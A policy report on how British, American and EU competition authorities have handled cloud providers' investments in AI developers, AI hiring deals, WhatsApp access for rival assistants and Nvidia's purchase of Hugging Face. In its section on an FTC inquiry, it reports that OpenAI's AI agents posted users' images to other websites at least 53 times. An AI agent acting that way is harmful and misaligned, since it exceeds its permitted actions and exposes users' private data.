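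The CMA thought that rights like these could add up to material influence, which Amazon denied. The CMA did not decide the point, because the deal failed both tests of size. Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA tried several definitions of what the two companies supplied but found none that gave them a 25 per cent share. A company could therefore invest $4 billion in one of the leading developers and fall outside British merger control because the developer still had few British sales.

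Parliament has partly closed that gap. Since January 2025 the CMA has also been able to review a deal if one company supplies at least a third of a good or service in the UK and has a British turnover above £350 million, provided the other has a link to the UK. The two need not compete. Amazon might well meet that test through its cloud business, where the CMA has put its share at 30 to 40 per cent. But the change does not reopen the 2024 decision, and the CMA would still have to show at least material influence.

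Alphabet had also invested billions in Anthropic, and the CMA opened its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) that July. This time the CMA did decide the question of influence, and found that Google had none in the legal sense. Google had non-voting shares and no board seat, and its agreements to supply computing power and distribute Anthropic's models were not exclusive. It probably helped that Anthropic could have turned to Amazon, its other rich backer in the same business, if Google had threatened to withhold chips, whereas for years OpenAI had only Microsoft.

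In the simplest case, Microsoft had put €15 million into the French developer Mistral, an investment that would convert into less than 1 per cent of Mistral's shares. The CMA was more concerned with the accompanying agreements, under which Mistral would train and distribute its models on Azure. It asked whether such agreements made the developer so dependent that the cloud provider could influence its policy, and concluded that these did not. It used the same test in the later cases. A supply contract can therefore amount to a merger in Britain even if the supplier owns no shares in the developer, but the CMA did not find that any of the developers was dependent enough on its contracts alone.

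In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, including two of its three founders. It also paid for a licence to Inflection's technology, reportedly in a deal worth about $650 million. The remaining company moved into other work. Although Microsoft did not buy Inflection itself, the CMA decided that the deal was a merger, because the team, its know-how and the licence together let Microsoft continue a substantial part of what Inflection had been doing. Microsoft had therefore, in effect, acquired a business. The European Commission took a similar view of the hiring.

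The CMA then cleared the deal on its merits. Pi had few British users, and neither it nor Inflection's models put much competitive pressure on Microsoft or its rivals. The legal point will probably matter in later cases, because it stops companies from avoiding merger control by hiring a developer's staff instead of buying its shares. In the invented market of five developers described earlier, D has lost its licence and A wants its engineers. A could not avoid review by hiring the whole team and licensing D's models instead of buying D. It could still make a few separate hires without a merger review, since ordinary recruitment isn't a merger.

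### Microsoft and OpenAI since the decision

In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft held a 27 per cent stake. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

Under the CMA's guidance, anyone with more than 25 per cent of a company's votes is presumed to have material influence. If Microsoft had been a new investor, a voting stake of that size would have gone a long way towards a relevant merger situation. But it had already had material influence for six years, so the stake alone did not take it to a higher level. The companies changed the commercial terms at the same time, and again six months later:

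| Terms from | Computing power and distribution | Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | OpenAI uses only Microsoft | Exclusive, but does not cover AGI |
| January 2025 | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity and keeps the API | Still exclusive |
| October 2025 | First refusal ends, OpenAI commits to buying $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft keeps the API | Extended to 2032 and to models built after AGI |
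| April 2026 | OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud | No longer exclusive, still runs to 2032 |

OpenAI has gained most of the commercial freedom that a regulator might have wanted for it, though no regulator ordered it. OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft would supply, and by 2025 it was valuable enough to bargain for better terms. Microsoft still has its shares in OpenAI and its licence, and OpenAI remains a very large customer.

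Eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers have challenged the old terms in an American court. Their complaint of 13 October 2025, Bathaee Dunne LLP's *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), accused Microsoft of using its exclusive supply deal to deprive OpenAI of computing power. They argued that this had raised prices and made ChatGPT slower and less capable while Microsoft prepared its own Copilot assistant. They described the deal as an agreement between competitors to limit output, which American law prohibits without requiring a detailed study of the market. They sued under the Sherman Act and California's antitrust and unfair competition statutes, seeking triple damages, an end to the restriction and, if necessary, an order for Microsoft to sell or separate its generative AI business.

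The subscribers' best evidence came from June 2025, when Microsoft let OpenAI buy computing power from Google. According to Bathaee Dunne LLP, OpenAI cut the price of its high-end model for software developers by 80 per cent the same day. The subscribers called this a natural experiment, but it is a weak one because prices for AI models were already falling quickly across the industry, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had started a price war months earlier. The plaintiffs who still subscribed to ChatGPT Plus when they sued were paying about $20 a month, the same as the others had paid in 2024 before they left, so the subscription price had not dropped when the restriction eased. The plaintiffs therefore had to argue that they should have received a better product for their money. They also had to explain why Microsoft would hold back sales from which it took a share.

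In December 2025 Microsoft asked the court to dismiss the case or send it to arbitration, arguing that the claims lacked factual support and made no economic sense, as Riley reported in *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit* (2025). The arbitration clause was in terms of use that the subscribers had accepted from OpenAI, not Microsoft. At a hearing on 9 April 2026, Microsoft argued that any injury was indirect and speculative. Judge P. Casey Pitts questioned Microsoft's argument for arbitration, according to Miller's *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (2026).

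In September the judge refused to order arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That claim mattered most for competition law, but its dismissal does not establish that the exclusive deal was lawful, because a ruling at this stage concerns what the subscribers alleged, before either side has proved anything. The claim most likely to have survived is the one under California's unfair competition law, which forbids "unfair" business practices as well as illegal ones.

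### Influence that is older than the licence

The OpenAI case shows what could happen on a larger scale if a state capped the number of developers. Suppose a cloud provider buys a fifth of developer B while ten companies are training frontier models. B has few British customers, so the deal falls below the CMA's size thresholds, or the CMA sees no harm in it and clears it. Three years later the government licenses three developers, including B. The cloud provider now has influence over a third of the licensed developers and could press B to favour its cloud over others. The licence has made the stake far more valuable, but the cloud provider has not acquired anything new, and the four-month limit for reviewing the original purchase has long passed.

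The CMA could try to foresee this by treating any investment in a possible future licence holder as important. But in 2019 it could not have known which small laboratory would matter, and challenging every such investment would have cut off money that developers badly needed. Anthropic, for example, might not have reached the frontier without investment from Amazon and Google.

British law can still address influence that one company has long held over another. A market investigation can lead to an order to sell a stake, and the bans on anticompetitive agreements and abuse of dominance apply to a contract for as long as it is in force. These remedies are slower than stopping a deal before it closes, and the CMA would have to prove harm in a market where the companies had been working together for years.

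A licence could also arguably bring an old partnership back under merger control. The CMA describes a new merger as arising when someone who already has material influence "becomes able to control" the company's policy. It opened the OpenAI inquiry because of a boardroom crisis, without any new purchase of shares. If the licence required B to train its models only in government-approved data centres, and B's investor owned the only ones with room, B might depend on its investor so heavily that influence had turned into control. The CMA has never tested that argument, and the investor would reply that the government had caused the change. If B could choose between several approved data centres, the argument would fail, because the investor would have no more control than before.

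## The FTC's study of AI partnerships and US enforcement since

The FTC examined three of the same partnerships as the CMA: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency order a company to answer written questions about its business, conduct and relations with other companies. The agency can do this even if there has been no merger and it doesn't suspect the company of breaking the law. It can publish what it learns, except for trade secrets.

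In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to all five companies. It asked for their contracts, the reasons for each deal, the subjects of regular meetings between the partners, and any study senior managers had made of the effect on competition. It also asked for whatever they had given other governments looking into the same deals. The companies supplied documents until September 2024. The agency's technology staff published their findings on 17 January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

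The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally. They took no evidence from rival developers, start-ups or customers. Confidentiality rules also required them to withhold many details, so readers often learn that "at least one" cloud provider did something, but not which one. The study is valuable mainly because it draws on the companies' internal documents, which are usually more candid than what a company tells a regulator.

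### What the partners agreed

The three cloud providers had invested more than $20 billion in the two developers, which had promised to spend billions on their investors' cloud services. The staff compiled these totals from public sources:

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
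| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The staff called this "circular spending". Suppose, with invented figures, that a cloud provider invests $4 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the provider's computing power. If supplying that power costs the provider $2.5 billion, it has paid a net $2.5 billion for shares worth $4 billion. A pension fund, which has no computing power to sell, would pay the full $4 billion. The provider's advantage shrinks when chips are scarce, because it could have sold the same capacity to someone else.

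The documents suggested that several of the companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, though one company had said publicly that its own were separate decisions. One cloud provider listed the cloud contract first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that it risked little, since it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the developer failed.

In return for investing, the providers received equity or rights to profits. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion. The providers also received some of the revenue from the developers' models, reportedly including revenue from the developers' own direct sales. Some of the companies recognised that a provider might one day buy its partner.

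The providers' rights to influence the developers varied. At least one provider could advise its partner and received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person had sat on both companies' boards for over three years.

The exclusivity terms went beyond OpenAI's promise to use only Microsoft's cloud. At least one developer could not release a new model itself before its cloud partner had it, or keep a substantially better version for its own service. Such a term protects the partner's customers, but it also stops the developer from competing on quality with a company that has invested in it.

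The partnerships gave the developers discounted computing power, technical help and access to the providers' business customers. Some of the discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, but FTC staff could not tell how they compared with the discounts other large customers had negotiated privately.

### How the partnerships might harm competition

The staff identified three ways in which the partnerships might harm competition, without estimating how likely any of them was.

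The partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers. A provider that owns part of a developer profits when that developer does well, which gives it a reason to refuse chips to the developer's rivals. The staff reported no case of a provider doing this deliberately, but they found that shortages were already keeping start-ups out. One provider wrote in 2023 that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed many chips for a short time and couldn't sign long contracts. According to an internal document, a few large customers with steep discounts were also taking a disproportionate share of scarce chips and hoarding them.

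Exclusive deals can also hurt rival cloud providers. If the largest developers are allowed to buy from only one cloud provider, the others have less reason to build data centres that a new developer might have rented.

On engineering talent, the staff pointed to deals in which a large company hired a start-up's leaders and licensed its technology, as Microsoft did with Inflection. In 2024 Amazon made such a deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. The staff left open whether the partnerships themselves would concentrate talent in a few firms, and these hiring deals are only indirect evidence that they would.

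A second possible harm is that a developer finds it too expensive to leave its cloud provider. If it has promised to spend $4 billion over five years and leaves after two, it may have to pay for capacity it no longer uses. Moving is also slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google each designed chips that developers could rent only from them, and code written for one kind of chip may need rewriting for another.

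This risk looks smaller now for the leading developers. Anthropic already used both Amazon and Google at the time of the study, and OpenAI has since gained the freedom to buy from Microsoft's competitors. A smaller developer with less bargaining power might not get the same freedom.

The third harm concerns confidential information. All three cloud providers make their own models, so they compete with the developers they finance. The documents showed partners sharing research methods, revenue figures and plans for chips, and at least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other. One provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's. Another called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" that showed what computing equipment AI would need. A provider could use such information to copy its partner's best product, and one of the companies described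 the risk of partners "cloning" research.

Cloud providers can also use their model platforms to learn about developers with whom they have no partnership. At least one provider tracked how often customers used its own models and how often they used other companies'. A provider can use such data to decide which models to imitate, much as a shop with its own brand of coffee can use its sales of other brands.

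A cap on the number of developers would probably increase this third harm the most. Suppose the state licenses only A, B and C, and A also runs the cloud on which B and C train and sell their models. With ten developers in the market, A might use what it sees to imitate B. With three, it might also see that neither B nor C is preparing a better or cheaper model, and decide that it can safely keep its own price high. A could do this without an agreement with B or C, so the ban on anticompetitive agreements might not apply unless the exchange of information was itself unlawful.

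### What Ferguson and Holyoak supported

All five commissioners voted to publish the report, including the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak. Both dissented from the section on possible harms, and each joined the other's statement.

In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement*, Ferguson (2025) supported publication because Congress and the public deserved to understand how the partnerships worked. He thought AI might be the greatest challenge the large technology companies had faced since becoming dominant. He therefore wanted the FTC to remain a "vigilant competition watchman" and make sure those companies did not blunt that challenge by controlling AI developers. He also warned against rushing to regulate AI, because doing so could strangle it or drive it abroad. He objected to drawing broad conclusions from a quick study of three deals, and advised readers to skip the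 section on harms or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

In her *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), Commissioner Melissa Holyoak agreed that the study advanced knowledge of the industry and left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play "significant roles" in shaping AI. She suggested that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between such companies restricted what consumers could say or see.

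Ferguson was right that the study could not show whether the harms were likely. The staff had acknowledged this, noting that a proper analysis would need evidence from other companies in the market. But the section he told readers to skip also contains some of the study's best evidence, including the provider's admission that it could not serve start-ups. Separating what the documents showed from what the staff feared would have been more useful.

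FTC chair Lina Khan, a Democrat, said the report showed how partnerships could lock developers in, deprive start-ups of inputs and reveal sensitive information. In his dissent, Ferguson accepted that large technology companies might use their control of AI developers to protect themselves, but wanted better evidence before the agency described how they might do so.

### What has followed

Ferguson became chairman three days after the report came out. The study has not led to any public case over the three partnerships. The FTC staff's report ends with a list of questions for later research, such as how providers share information between the teams that invest in developers and the teams that compete with them, and how providers might steer customers towards their own models.

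The competition investigation closest to the study is a broad FTC inquiry into Microsoft's cloud business, software licences and AI products, which the press reported in November 2024, near the end of Khan's term. One complaint was that Microsoft's licence terms made it expensive to run its software on a rival's cloud. The inquiry continued under Ferguson, and in February 2026 the press reported that the agency was demanding information from Microsoft's competitors. The FTC had not accused Microsoft of a violation at that point. The inquiry could affect where AI developers' customers run software, but it is not about Microsoft's influence over OpenAI.

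The Justice Department has come closer to separating an AI developer from its investor. In August 2024 it won a ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and that November it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department withdrew the request in March 2025, saying that a ban on such stakes could have unintended consequences for AI, and asked instead for advance notice of future investments. In September 2025 the court barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute several products, including its Gemini assistant, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Both sides have appealed.

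That case suggests that a court can act on AI once it has found a monopoly in another market. The court could stop Google from using its position in search to win customers for Gemini without first deciding whether Google was dominant in AI. But the case began in 2020, and the order came almost five years later. A court that moved that slowly against a newly licensed group of developers could not protect the companies that had just lost their customers.

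The FTC's most prominent inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic concerns whether they treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, not competition. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency sent each company a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its AI agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to other websites at least 53 times, according to *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026). The FTC was also expected to scrutinise METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had helped both companies review incidents.

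Such an inquiry can protect users from false claims about safety. It would not normally address whether the companies charge too much or keep rivals out, and its remedies could even raise the cost of entry if they required safeguards that only large developers could afford.

### The official case for restraint

The Trump administration has argued that enforcement could hold AI back. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to ensure they did not rest on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also called for a review of the agency's past orders and settlements, with the aim of changing or cancelling any that imposed such a burden.

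The plan led the FTC to cancel a 2024 order that December against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write customer reviews. Ferguson and Holyoak had opposed the order when the agency proposed it. That was a consumer protection case, however, and the FTC continued its Microsoft inquiry, which also began under the previous administration. The instruction has therefore not stopped the FTC from investigating a large AI company, though it may have discouraged cases that nobody outside the agency knows about.

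The argument for restraint also relies on the market being competitive. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House official, spoke of "at least five frontier AI labs". That is more competition than in many technology markets, such as search, which has had one dominant company for two decades. If five developers are spending heavily to overtake one another, a mistaken lawsuit could do more damage than waiting.

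But American merger policy treats even a market of five equal firms as highly concentrated. Having five firms also matters less if some of them depend on others in the group. Google, for example, both competes with Anthropic and owns part of it.

A cap on licenses would weaken the argument further. If the government licensed the same five developers and refused everyone else, Baasch's count would not change, but the five would no longer face the threat of a sixth competitor.

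The Justice Department has meanwhile stated a concern about collaboration between AI companies. That concern complicates an argument based on the number of developers, because five companies that coordinate may compete no more than two companies would. Some collaboration may be harmless, such as sharing a warning about a security flaw without agreeing on what to sell or when. It is hard for companies to know where the agencies draw the line. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had been in place since 2000.

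### The Supreme Court and the FTC's independence

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it wanted the agency to be partly independent of the president. The agency has up to five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, and by law the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, after President Franklin Roosevelt tried to dismiss a commissioner.

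In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told Slaughter that keeping her on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse her of misconduct. She sued and won in a lower court, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three and overturned the 1935 decision (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). A president can now remove a commissioner over a policy disagreement.

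Before the ruling, a president who wanted the FTC to drop a case against a favoured company could appoint sympathetic commissioners as seats opened and choose the chairman from among the commissioners, but he could not lawfully dismiss commissioners for voting to sue. Now he can, so they might take his wishes into account even if he never threatens them.

The ruling changes less than it might seem, because the Justice Department enforces much of the same law and has always answered to the president, and presidents have always influenced the FTC through appointments. But the FTC used to have some legal protection from the White House, and now neither federal competition agency does.

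That matters more when the same government decides which developers may operate. Suppose officials have approved developers A, B and C, and the armed forces have come to rely on A. The FTC then finds that A is refusing to supply software companies that compete with A's products. A lawsuit might weaken a company that the administration has chosen and needs. The president could tell the commissioners to drop the case, and dismiss them if they refused. A president could also use an antitrust investigation to punish a developer that had refused a government request.

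Neither has clearly happened to an AI developer at the FTC, but the roles overlap. Ferguson was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic when Trump named him in October 2026 as one of four leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force", which coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and others. He is therefore also helping to decide how the government should work with the two companies. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff and has no budget or legal authority. It must also produce a report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility for it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

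Ferguson defended presidential control of the FTC when Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, saying that the president's power to remove commissioners was necessary for democratic accountability. On this view, voters cannot hold anyone responsible for an agency that the president does not direct, and unelected commissioners should not be able to obstruct the policy that voters chose. Ferguson also still holds that the agency has a role in AI. Under him, it has continued the Microsoft inquiry and opened one into two of the country's leading developers, which is some evidence that an agency under the president's control need not be lenient.

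The accountability argument is stronger for broad policy than for individual cases. Voters can judge whether a president is generally too soft on large companies. They will rarely know that the FTC dropped a particular investigation, or why, because it usually keeps investigations confidential.

State attorneys general can also sue under federal antitrust law, as can companies and consumers who have suffered harm, and the president cannot dismiss any of them. These plaintiffs would matter more if the federal agencies held back from suing licensed developers. But they cannot order a section 6(b) study, and a private plaintiff normally cannot demand the other side's documents until it persuades a judge that its claim is plausible. The ChatGPT subscribers' antitrust claim against Microsoft failed at that stage.

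## The European Commission and AI companies based abroad

Most of the leading AI models that Europeans use come from American companies, and the EU's best-known developer, Mistral, is much smaller than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If the US government licensed three developers and kept out the rest, European customers would face the same three sellers as American ones, but European governments would have had no say in choosing them. Any European check on the three would come mainly from the European Commission, the EU's executive, which enforces EU competition law alongside national authorities. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, wherever it is based.

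### Microsoft and OpenAI in Brussels

In January 2024 the Commission invited comments on competition in generative AI. It also announced that it was checking whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI counted as a merger and looking at other agreements between large digital companies and AI developers.

EU merger law applies only if one company gains lasting control of another. Control means being able to exercise decisive influence, for instance through a veto over the other company's budget or choice of senior managers. A minority shareholder can have this much influence, but the test is much harder to meet than Britain's, which requires only material influence.

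On 28 June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. The CMA came to a similar conclusion in March 2025. But the Commission published no reasoned decision, so outsiders cannot tell how it assessed the board crisis of November 2023 or OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing power.

Vestager added that the Commission was sending Microsoft and OpenAI more questions to find out whether their exclusivity clauses could harm competitors. This moved the matter from merger control to the law on anticompetitive agreements and abuse of dominance, which does not require the Commission to prove that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. The questions led to no public case, and the two companies have since given up most of the exclusivity themselves.

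### Deals that are too small to review

A merger normally goes to the Commission only if the companies have combined worldwide sales above €5 billion and at least two of them each sell more than €250 million a year in the EU. An alternative test for deals that span several countries requires at least two of the companies to each have EU sales of more than €100 million. The purchase of a start-up with an excellent model but few customers meets neither test, whatever the price.

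OpenAI and Anthropic now sell so much that a merger between them would almost certainly meet the EU's turnover thresholds for merger review. The thresholds are more likely to miss the purchase of a company that might have become the next frontier developer, or of one that makes tools all the developers use.

For a few years the Commission could review some deals that fell below the thresholds. Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets a member country refer a deal to the Commission if it affects trade between member countries and threatens competition significantly in that country. In 2021 the Commission began encouraging countries to refer deals that they had no power to review themselves. It first did this when Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, was buying Grail, which had developed a blood test for cancer and had no sales in Europe. France and five other countries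 asked the Commission to review the deal, and the Commission prohibited it in 2022.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 3 September 2024 that the Commission had no authority to review the case. A country with its own merger law cannot refer a deal to the Commission if that law does not allow the country to examine it. The judges thought that companies must be able to tell in advance whether a deal needs approval, and that only legislators can change the thresholds.

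The judgment ended the Commission's review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection within about two weeks, as all seven countries that had requested the review withdrew their requests. The CMA had assessed the deal's effects and cleared it that month, but the Commission never assessed them. Germany's competition authority decided in November 2024 that the deal was a merger, but that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for the authority to intervene.

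A country with no merger law can still refer deals to the European Commission, which has noted that the EU's General Court rejected a drinks company's challenge to one such referral, from Luxembourg. Several other countries, including Italy, Denmark and Ireland, have given their competition authorities call-in powers, which let them examine a deal below the usual thresholds if it seems to endanger competition. The Commission maintains that these authorities can also refer such deals, since they can review them under their own law.

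Nvidia is challenging that view in court. In 2024 it agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software allocates AI chips among computing tasks, for a reported $700 million. Italy called in the deal and referred it to the Commission, which cleared it that December without conditions, finding that customers would still have other software to choose from. Nvidia still sued over the referral, arguing that a power as discretionary as Italy's leaves companies with the same uncertainty that the Illumina judgment was meant to end.

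The General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. Nvidia will keep Run:ai whatever the judges decide. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will lose its main way of reviewing small AI deals, at least until an appeal. Even if the Commission wins, it can review such a deal only when a country with the right powers notices it in time.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

The ruling could soon matter for a much larger purchase, Nvidia's acquisition of Hugging Face, which runs the website where developers most often share AI models that anyone can download. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the deal in September and expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. The EU's thresholds for reviewing a deal depend on sales rather than price. Outside estimates put Hugging Face's worldwide revenue at about $70 million in 2023. Unless its European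 sales have grown to well over that amount, the Commission would need a referral to review the deal.

In the United States, by contrast, the agencies can challenge a deal of any size. The Justice Department is examining whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The review runs alongside a broader investigation of Nvidia that began several years ago (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*).

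鲍 gives more detail in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of the Reuters report. Officials have also looked at Run:ai, at Nvidia's 2025 purchase of the software company SchedMD, and at Nvidia's agreement to license technology and hire engineers from the chip start-up Groq. They want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq's processors. Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds. The investigation began under President Biden, and 鲍 stresses that it is not evidence of wrongdoing and may never lead to a lawsuit.

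Hugging Face would matter more if the state capped the number of frontier developers, because companies without a licence would probably make smaller models and release many of them there. Nvidia supplies chips to the leading developers and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If it bought Hugging Face, it would own the main outlet for their cheapest competition. It would also have a reason to support the site, because people who download models need chips to run them.

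If no country can refer the deal, European authorities can still use the law on abuse of dominance. In *Towercast* (2023), the Court of Justice decided that a national authority can use that law against a dominant company's purchase of a competitor even when merger control does not apply. The authority would first have to prove dominance. France may be the best prepared to do so, since its competition authority has spent years investigating Nvidia and had almost finished by July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

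### AI assistants on WhatsApp

The Commission has acted faster on conduct than on deals. Its main AI case concerns Meta, which owns WhatsApp and makes the assistant Meta AI. Meta provides an interface that businesses use to connect their systems to WhatsApp, and until late 2025 other companies used this interface to offer their AI assistants inside the app. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced a ban on general-purpose assistants other than its own. OpenAI and Microsoft withdrew theirs from WhatsApp in January 2026.

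The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into Meta's ban on rivals' access to WhatsApp, and sent Meta its preliminary objections in February 2026. In March Meta let the rivals back in for a fee, but the Commission thought this was in practice as bad as the ban. On 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

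The Commission's order against Meta is an interim measure, which it can impose before it has proved an infringement. It must show that the company appears at first sight to have broken the law and that competition will otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The Commission has used this power only twice since the present rules took effect in 2004, the first time against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover.

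ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and that the order will last until June 2029 unless the case ends sooner. The Commission published the full decision in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta, confirms that Meta appealed to the General Court in August. The main investigation is still open.

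Meta's argument about need is reasonable at least for OpenAI, because ChatGPT reaches hundreds of millions of people through its own app. The argument is weaker for an unknown newcomer, and the Commission was most concerned about smaller companies. Teresa Ribera, the present competition commissioner, said in a speech released by the European Commission that half of the complainants, who wanted access, were American AI companies.

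The order came less than eight months after Meta announced its ban. By comparison, Europe's top court did not uphold a €4.1 billion fine on Google over its Android system until July 2026, eight years after the Commission's decision, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*. A start-up that has lost its customers cannot wait that long, so interim measures are probably the Commission's most useful power in a market that changes as fast as AI.

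The case would be harder to repeat against a company that makes only AI. The Commission relied on WhatsApp's position in messaging, which it dated back to at least January 2023, so it did not have to decide who was dominant in AI assistants. Anthropic has no comparable messaging service, so to bring a similar case against it, the Commission would have to establish that Anthropic was dominant in AI itself.

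### Publishers' content in Google's AI

In December 2025 the Commission also opened a case on how Google uses other people's work for AI. It suspects that Google uses publishers' articles in its AI summaries and conversational search mode without paying properly for them. A newspaper that refuses to allow this may lose its place in ordinary search results and much of its readership. The Commission is also examining whether Google trains its models on YouTube videos without paying their creators, while forbidding rival developers to train on them.

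That last point affects competition between developers most directly. If only Google can train its models on YouTube videos, it has an advantage that rivals cannot buy. The case was a year old in December 2026. Investigations of this size usually take several years, and EU law sets no deadline for them.

### What the Digital Markets Act covers

Abuse cases are slow partly because the Commission has to prove dominance and harm each time. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids this by setting rules in advance for "gatekeepers", large companies through which other businesses reach their customers. Its duties began to apply in March 2024. The Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA in April 2025, and in 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services.

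The Digital Markets Act applies only to the types of service it lists, which do not include AI models. Virtual assistants are listed, but legislators had products such as Siri and Alexa in mind, and the Commission named no assistant when it designated the first gatekeepers in 2023. A chatbot might count as a virtual assistant or, if it searches the web, as a search engine. So far the Act has affected AI assistants mainly through its rules for other services. For example, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations* that the Commission ordered Google to open Android to rival assistants and to share search data with competitors.

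Cloud services are on the list too, but until 8 December 2026 no cloud provider was a gatekeeper. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* that a service normally qualifies if it has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, and its owner is large enough. Cloud providers sell mostly to companies, so their individual users are hard to count. The Commission therefore investigated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses individually and designated both. In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the European Commission gives reasons including nearly two decades of leadership and technical features that make it hard for customers to leave. It also thought the companies' heavy investment in AI was reinforcing their position.

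Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply with the EU's rules for cloud gatekeepers. Amazon intends to challenge its designation in court, and Microsoft has complained that the Commission left out Google's cloud, according to *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026).

As Kirkwood points out, few of the Act's duties were written with cloud services in mind. Amazon will have to let customers move their data elsewhere continuously and in real time, which would help a developer change providers. The Act's duty to make different companies' services work together does not cover clouds, although Ribera said on the day of the designations that the Commission was considering extending it to them. The Act requires fair terms of access only for app stores, search engines and social networks. It would not make Amazon rent scarce chips to a start-up, or make a licensed developer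 sell its model to anyone.

### When EU law applies to conduct abroad

EU competition law can apply to a licensed developer even if its engineers, data centres and licence are in the United States. Under the effects doctrine, the law covers conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU.

The doctrine's leading merger case arose in the 1990s, when Gencor and Lonrho planned to combine their South African platinum mines. South Africa's competition authority had no objection, but the Commission prohibited the deal because it would have left European buyers facing two dominant suppliers. Gencor argued that the Commission had no authority over a merger of mines in South Africa. In 1999 the court upheld the prohibition because the merger's effects on European buyers met all three conditions. It also found no conflict between the two sets of laws, because South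 Africa had allowed the merger but not required it.

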